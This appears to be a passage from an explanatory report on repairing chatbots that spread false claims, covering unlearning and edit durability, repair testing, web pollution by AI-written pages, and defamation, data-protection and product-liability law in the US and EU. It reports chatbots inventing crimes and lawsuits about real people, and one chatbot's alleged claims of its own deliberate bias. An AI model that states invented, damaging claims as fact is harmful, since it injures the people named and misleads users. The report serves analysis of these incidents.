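Even harmless fine-tuning can restore unlearned answers. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn the full names of fictional authors and then trained it on other questions. Questions in the same format about other authors restored the names more readily than differently worded questions about the original authors. A museum that removes the Edison myth from its chatbot could therefore bring it back by training the chatbot on similarly worded questions about other inventors. In the study, paraphrasing the material in many ways before unlearning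 it made the names less likely to return.

These recoveries happen partly because a model can stop giving an answer without losing what it learned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes facts that a model could no longer give after learning newer ones. Facts learned from repeated statements still kept about 69% of their increase in log-probability from training.

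### Edits after more training

Knowledge editing suits false claims better because it puts a different answer in place of the old one. The danger is that the edit disappears when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this in 254 configurations. These results are for 1,000 facts edited with a method called AlphaEdit:

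| Model | Edits that worked before fine-tuning | After training an adapter (LoRA) | After training all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |

The damage varies too much between models to predict from one case. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) found that fine-tuning generally made GPT-2 XL lose edited facts more readily than facts it had learned in pretraining. When they fine-tuned only the last few of its 48 layers, well away from the edit, the edited facts survived about as well as the pretrained ones.

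Cheng and colleagues found almost the opposite. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers erased more edits than fine-tuning every layer. They made many edits at once with different methods, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, an operator can't assume that an edit will survive later training just because that training doesn't change the edited layers.

A different design would make such repairs easier. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that keeps much of its factual knowledge in an external memory, so a developer can remove a claim by deleting its entry. In a standard unlearning test, this worked without harming the model's other abilities. But developers have to build a model this way from the start, so the design doesn't help with an existing chatbot.

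### An acceptance test

The operator should decide what counts as success before making the repair, and then put the same questions to the old and new versions:

| Questions | Problem they can reveal |
|---|---|
| The original prompts, with the earlier conversation | The reported error is still there |
| New phrasings, indirect questions and other languages | The repair covers only the original wording |
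| Tasks that use the fact, such as writing a timeline | The direct answer is right but the falsehood survives elsewhere |
| Related facts, such as the dates of Edison's patents | The repair has damaged nearby knowledge |
| Unrelated facts | The repair has damaged the model generally |

Testers need to run each set with search on and with search off, using the same compressed version of the model that users will get. They should again label refusals separately.

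Someone should read the answers for meaning instead of searching for the original words. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The trained models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but a search for "183" would have missed eight of those 15 because they didn't give the number.

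The 3/*n* rule of thumb also gives a rough upper bound on how often a repaired model still makes the claim. For the exact 95% bound, let *p* be the true rate. The chance of *n* independent answers without the claim is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Answers with no repeat | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

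So if none of 300 answers repeats the false claim, the rate is probably below about 1%. For a chatbot that gets the question a million times, that could still mean up to 10,000 false answers. If one of the 300 repeats the claim, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The operator needs 300 answers with search on and another 300 with it off, because a bound for one setting doesn't apply to the other.

Asking 300 phrasings once each is better than asking 30 phrasings ten times each. If each phrasing either always triggers the claim or never does, repeating it adds no information. In that case, if none of the 30 phrasings triggers the claim, the test shows only that probably fewer than about 9.5% of all phrasings do.

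The operator should repeat the whole test a few weeks later and after every model update. By then, the search engine may have found new copies of the page, or further fine-tuning may have weakened the repair.

### How the claim gets back in

A repaired chatbot can pick up the false claim again from a copied page or from text that an AI system wrote before the repair. If a user posts one of the chatbot's old answers online, a search tool can retrieve it and a developer can include it in training data.

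Some systems are also designed to turn retrieved text into stored knowledge. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads retrieved documents and acts as the teacher for a separate trained memory, so the system can use the information without searching again. If a document were false, the memory would probably learn the falsehood, and blocking the page afterwards wouldn't remove it.

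In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated what happens when AI-written pages accumulate in a search system. They collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions. A small model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 more articles per question. In one version, it combined the original pages into polished articles, as a content farm might. In the other, it wrote misleading articles with wrong names and numbers. The table shows the results with BM25, a common method that ranks pages by matching keywords.

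| AI-written share of all pages | Content-farm articles in the top ten | Answer accuracy | Misleading articles in the top ten | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 69.5% | 14.0% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 24.3% | 66.8% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 19.0% | 65.6% |

When a language model ranked the pages instead, it kept almost all the misleading articles out of the top ten, but about 80% of the results were still content-farm articles. The model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited the misleading articles under either ranking method.

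The experiment shows that a search system can come to rely on rewritten versions of a few original pages while its accuracy barely changes. Accuracy stayed steady partly because the content-farm articles were correct more often than the original pages (67% against 52%), so the experiment doesn't show that AI-written pages make answers worse. The live web may also behave differently.

This weakens the rule about independent sources, since ten differently worded articles may all come from one page. It also makes blocking less effective, because a rewritten article can repeat the false claim without any of the blocked page's phrases. After a repair, the operator can regularly search the web for the claim's most distinctive details, such as an invented name or a wrong date, which are more likely than whole sentences to survive rewriting. Developers who train on users' conversations should also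 search those conversations for the claim, since they may contain false answers from before the repair.

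## Who is legally responsible, and for which source of error

Most false claims by chatbots break no law. Nobody has grounds to sue, for example, when a chatbot credits Edison alone with the light bulb. A company is more likely to be sued if its chatbot makes a damaging false statement about a living person or a business, or if someone relies on a false answer and gets hurt. Courts don't usually ask whether an error came from the model's weights or from a web page, but the source can affect the answers to the questions they do ask.

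| Legal question | How the source can matter |
|---|---|
| Whose statement is it? | Another publisher may have made the claim first, or the model may have made it up |
| What did the provider know? | Nobody can know about a new invention, but staff may have had complaints about a recurring one |
| Did the provider take reasonable care? | Screening search results and screening training data take different precautions |
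| Could it have corrected the error? | Blocking a page is usually faster than changing the weights |
| Who else contributed? | The page's publisher or a company that fine-tuned the model may share responsibility |

### Fault in American defamation law

In the United States, someone who sues for defamation generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to a third party, and that the defendant was at fault. Private individuals usually have to prove at least negligence, which is a lack of reasonable care. Public figures have to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Actual malice doesn't require ill will. Public figures need clear and convincing evidence of it, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

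The Supreme Court developed these rules for newspapers, where someone writes and edits each story. Nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, so usually nobody there knows it's false. That makes actual malice hard to prove unless someone has already complained.

These are the main American cases:

| Case | Product | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | ChatGPT | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
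| Battle v. Microsoft | Bing | A judge sent it to arbitration in October 2024 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Meta AI | Settled in August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | AI Overviews | Back in Minnesota state court since January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Bard, Gemini and related products | A judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | AI Overviews | A judge let most of it proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October |

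### An invented lawsuit

Walters v. OpenAI has the best evidence about the source of the error. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had filed that day against Washington's attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a link, which ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open. After what ABA Journal describes as "additional queries", ChatGPT wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group.

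The model had no internet access and limited knowledge of events after 2021. Neither search nor pretraining could have supplied an accusation from a lawsuit filed that day, so the claim was almost certainly a confabulation. Riehl and Walters later tried to reproduce it, but there is no evidence that ChatGPT repeated the error.

The court used the training cutoff to decide what a reader would believe. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that the judge found a reasonable person in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because the lawsuit was filed after the cutoff and ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors.

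Walters also lost on fault and damages. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he admitted that the answer hadn't harmed him. The judge rejected his argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because that rule would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful the company was. Goldman points out that judging care by industry standards is a problem because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets them.

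### Mixed-up identities

Several of the other cases seem to involve a system that combined true information about different people or companies. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 after Bing mixed accurate details about him with accurate details about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. The court sent the case to arbitration without deciding how the error arose, and because arbitration is usually private, the evidence may never become public.

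Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, discovered in September 2024 that an AI Overview said the state's attorney general was suing it. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint, goes through the four cited pages one at a time:

- A newspaper article about hidden fees in solar sales didn't mention a state lawsuit against Wolf River.
- Neither did a customer review.
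- The attorney general's announcement concerned a real lawsuit against other companies and never mentioned Wolf River.
- A local news report about that lawsuit didn't mention it either.

If that's right, none of the cited pages contained the false claim, and the overview probably attached the real lawsuit to the wrong company. The query, "wolf river electric lawsuit", may have contributed too. Google's autocomplete also suggested that phrase. An investigator could test this explanation by rerunning the query without the two pages about the real lawsuit. The complaint alone can't rule out an uncited page or the model's weights as the source of the claim.

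Reason's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers this case much stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business, including a canceled $150,000 contract. Wolf River has estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The January 2026 ruling concerned only Google's attempt to move the case to federal court, which came too late, and didn't address the source of the error.

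James Keene's case shows how a citation can hurt the provider. Keene, a former drug dealer, went undercover in prison for the FBI to get evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. In 2025 several AI Overviews said Keene was serving a life sentence, and one said it was for murdering three women. Each cited a Wikipedia page that didn't contain these claims, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Hall is serving a life sentence, so the system probably confused the two men.

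Google argued that readers could check the linked page. Judge Thomas Durkin rejected this, at least for now, because many ordinary users would have no reason to check and because a citation suggests the overview is summarizing verifiable facts. He also distinguished the case from Walters, since someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts and hasn't asked an AI to write something. He relied on the mismatch between the overview and the page, but he didn't have to decide what caused it.

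### Starbuck's two lawsuits

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, including a claim that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) notes that Meta AI writes original text in response to prompts, so the wording of the prompts matters as evidence. The parties settled before any court examined where the claims originated.

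Starbuck's lawsuit against Google concerns 22 statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a nonexistent criminal record. He says Google's products also invented sources for these statements, which would suggest confabulation. But Judge Adams's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) uses "Google AI" for several products at once, so it doesn't show which answers involved a search. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a Google spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023", but that doesn't explain the 2025 statements.

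Some of Starbuck's evidence consists of the chatbot's own alleged statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. Adams called the theory "sensational" but allowed it to proceed, because at this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether the facts alleged are possible. The statements would be weak evidence at a trial, because chatbots are unreliable about where their own answers came from and a model's weights would not record how many people had seen a particular claim. Google's logs would be much better evidence on both points.

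### Whether Section 230 protects an AI summary

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", so people generally can't sue Google over a false statement on a page in its search results. But the protection doesn't cover a company's own content, and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a content provider.

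Section 230, a US law, generally shields websites from liability for other people's content. A company could argue that it also covers AI summaries because they are a more advanced kind of search result. Search engines have long selected, ranked and shortened other people's text, the company could say, and the protection would mean little if any rewording removed it. The opposing argument is that the model chooses the words and can change the source's meaning. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in Gonzalez v. Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and isn't protected. The Court didn't decide the question.

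An influential test asks whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, the source of the error could be decisive:

| What happened | Case for protection |
|---|---|
| The answer quotes a false sentence from a page | Strongest, because the page's author made the claim |
| The answer turns a page's "accused of" into "convicted of" | Weak, because the model added the damaging part |
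| The answer combines true pages about two people | Weak, because neither page was false |
| The model repeats a falsehood from its training data | Uncertain, because someone else made the claim but the developer trained the model on it |
| The model made the claim up | Very weak, because nobody else provided it |

Citation tracing could help either side. In the Wolf River and Keene cases, the cited pages apparently didn't make the claims, which weakens a defense that the claims came from other people's content.

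Neither Walters nor the July ruling in Starbuck v. Google settles the question. OpenAI cited only Georgia statutes in its brief, and Google's three arguments for dismissal concerned damages, publication and actual malice. Google also assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory.

### German rulings on AI answers

German courts have been quicker to treat an AI answer as the company's own statement. On May 28, 2026, the Munich I Regional Court ruled against Google over AI Overviews that linked two publishing companies to scams. The system had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*.

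As in the American mix-ups, the error seems to have arisen when the system combined its sources, which helped the publishers. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court found the overview organized material from several sources in a way that none of them had, and gave an independent answer instead of a list of results. According to Connor, the court also rejected the argument that users could check the links, calling the overview "a self-contained statement".

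The court ordered Google to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The order is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that Google described the case as concerning narrow, specific errors.

Two other German decisions from September 2025 point to the same approach, though with different results. A Hamburg court issued a preliminary order against xAI after Grok falsely said that Campact, a campaign group, got money from taxpayers. A Frankfurt court rejected a medical association's complaint about an AI Overview on an operation because it didn't consider the overview wrong when read as a whole.

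American plaintiffs wouldn't necessarily win on the same facts. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding anyone at fault, so it matters less whether an engineer could have foreseen the error. Someone who wants compensation generally still has to prove fault.

### Data protection and the Holmen complaint

People in the European Union and Norway can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people. Companies must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. People can ask for a copy of their data, a correction or, in some circumstances, erasure. They don't have to show that the falsehood damaged their reputation, but they must show harm to get compensation.

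In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer was a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third, mixed with true details including his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

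By then, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. But noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the system, and a correct answer with search on can't rule that out.

Erasure is harder to define if the model made the story up. The model may only have a tendency to write crime stories about unfamiliar Norwegian names, with no document to delete and no stored sentence about a murder. Asking the same question about other private individuals, as a control, would help show whether the model had learned something about Holmen or would invent crimes for many people.

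Regulators also disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights would apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data can't be assumed to be anonymous in every case. Filtering Holmen's name out of the answers might be enough under Hamburg's view, but under the Board's he may have rights over the model too. A regulator would still have to consider what correction is feasible.

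A false claim from a web page is simpler to deal with. The person it describes can ask the publisher to correct it, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that a search engine must remove a link if the person shows that the information is manifestly inaccurate. An AI company that keeps using the page after receiving such evidence would struggle to argue that it had taken every reasonable step.

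### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which each member state implements through its own law, applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems. People with a claim have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove negligence.

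The directive covers:

- death and physical injury
- medically recognized harm to mental health
- damage to property, unless people use it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes

Only individuals can claim under the directive. It doesn't cover lost business or damage to reputation on their own, so it wouldn't help a company like Wolf River. It might help someone who follows false medical advice from a chatbot and becomes ill.

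Even then, the company could argue that the information was at fault, not the software. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The court ruled that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. A chatbot's answer differs from a printed column because software generates it, but courts haven't yet settled how much that matters.

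The source of the error could affect a company's defenses. A developer isn't normally liable if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, and a false web page might have appeared months later. But the developer can't use that defense if the defect comes from software, updates or a connected service under its control, which may include the chatbot's search tool. If a false page and a defect in the chatbot both caused the injury, the victim could still claim the full amount from the developer, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the developer owes the injured person.

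The disclosure rules may be the most useful part for tracing an error. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

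### Other people who contributed

The person who publishes a false page is responsible for it under ordinary defamation law, although the author of an anonymous page may be impossible to find. If the AI confabulated the claim, there is no such publisher to sue.

A business that puts a chatbot on its website can be responsible for the chatbot's false claims even if it didn't build the model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 because its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that a linked page gave the correct rule. The tribunal rejected both arguments.

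Fine-tuning can shift responsibility too. Under the new directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market, can be liable as a manufacturer. If a clinic fine-tuned a model and the model then recommended a dangerous dose, comparing its answers before and after fine-tuning would provide important evidence. If the original model already recommended that dose, the clinic would have a stronger case against the model's developer.

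When either of two sources could have produced the claim on its own, the party responsible for one shouldn't be able to avoid liability by blaming the other. If several causes were each enough to produce a harm, American courts generally treat each as a cause, even though removing one wouldn't have prevented the harm. So a developer whose model learned a false accusation in training can't necessarily defend itself by showing that a web page would have led the model to make the same accusation anyway.

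### Whether a retrieved falsehood deserves more leniency

AI companies arguably deserve more leniency for false claims their chatbots retrieve, because someone else wrote the false page, often to deceive people, and the companies have no practical way to verify every page on the web before a chatbot uses it. American law has traditionally been more lenient with bookshops and libraries than with publishers, holding them responsible only if they know or should know that they are distributing something defamatory. With a link, the injured person can also see whom to contact. If companies faced the same liability for retrieved claims as for invented ones, they might remove search or refuse to answer questions about people, even when the answer would be accurate and useful.

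One objection is that a chatbot selects a claim and presents it as an answer, rather than just showing the user a page. That is closer to what a newspaper does when it repeats a rumor. Under American common law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as responsible as the person who first made it. With live search, the company also has a chance to compare sources as the chatbot answers, which it doesn't have when the falsehood comes from training data.

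If responsibility depends on what a company could reasonably have done, there is also a stronger case for holding it responsible for retrieved claims, because blocking a known bad page is easier than immediately retraining a model. But the developer chose the training data and method, and outsiders can't inspect or correct the weights of a closed model. Leniency for learned errors could leave the injured person with no remedy.

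Leniency makes the most sense when the chatbot accurately attributes a claim to a page and nobody has told the company that the claim is false. The case for leniency is much weaker once the chatbot states the claim as fact, exaggerates it or keeps using the page after a credible complaint. A rule based only on a claim's source would also encourage companies to attach links to everything, including claims the chatbot made up.

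### How notice changes the position

Once someone reports an error to a company, leaving it uncorrected can become a choice. Walters didn't tell OpenAI about the false answer before suing. He also never asked for a retraction, a request that Georgia law required for punitive damages.

Starbuck, by contrast, says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and sent letters that reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements. Adams found that the letters could support actual malice if they identified the same claims, reached the people responsible and led to no correction. Starbuck still has to prove all of this. The judge didn't know what the letters said, because neither side had given the court copies.

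Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes an amended complaint that relies even more on notice. Keene says he complained three times in 2025 and Google apologized, but on June 15, 2026 an AI Overview again said he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. The same error appeared before and after Google changed models in January, which suggests that the retrieved pages contributed to it, although both models could have learned it in training.

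Keene also objects to overviews that made different claims, such as that he was a "successful drug/gun dealer". A company that receives a complaint about one falsehood doesn't necessarily know about the next one, particularly if the model writes each answer from scratch, but it has a reason to test other questions about the same person.

In the Munich case, the publishers sent Google a formal warning, but a search on February 10, 2026, still returned a similar answer. A useful notice includes an explanation of why the statement is false, the incident record, and a request that the company preserve its records, because a claimant may need them long after the company would normally delete them.

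### The logs a claimant would need

A screenshot and a good incident record can show what one user saw, but they rarely show what happened inside the system. The company's records could fill most of the gaps:

| Record | What it could help prove |
|---|---|
| Answers given to other users | Who received the false claim, and how often |
| Search queries, retrieved pages and the text passed to the model | Whether another publisher made the claim |
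| Model version, system prompt, memories and tool settings | Whether an update, an instruction or a saved note contributed |
| Warnings displayed with the answer | What a reasonable reader would have understood |
| Complaints, and who handled them | What the company knew, and when |
| Blocks, edits and test results | Whether correction was feasible and whether it worked |
| Relevant training and fine-tuning data | Whether the model could have learned the claim |

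Logs can help a company as much as a claimant. OpenAI used logs of both of Riehl's conversations in its defense, including the one with the accurate summary. In Keene's case, Google says AI Overviews carry a disclaimer, but Keene's lawyer says test searches showed none. A record of the warnings users saw could settle that dispute.

American claimants can usually demand such records only after a judge refuses to dismiss the case. Courts may then order extensive disclosure. In news publishers' copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Europeans can ask for their own personal data under the GDPR without suing, but that doesn't entitle them to other users' conversations or a company's full training data.

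Claimants should ask for a controlled replay as well as the logs. If the company still has the original model, an independent expert could run the replay while keeping trade secrets confidential. If the company has deleted the model or the retrieved text, the expert may be unable to tell where the error came from, even if nobody disputes that the answer was false.
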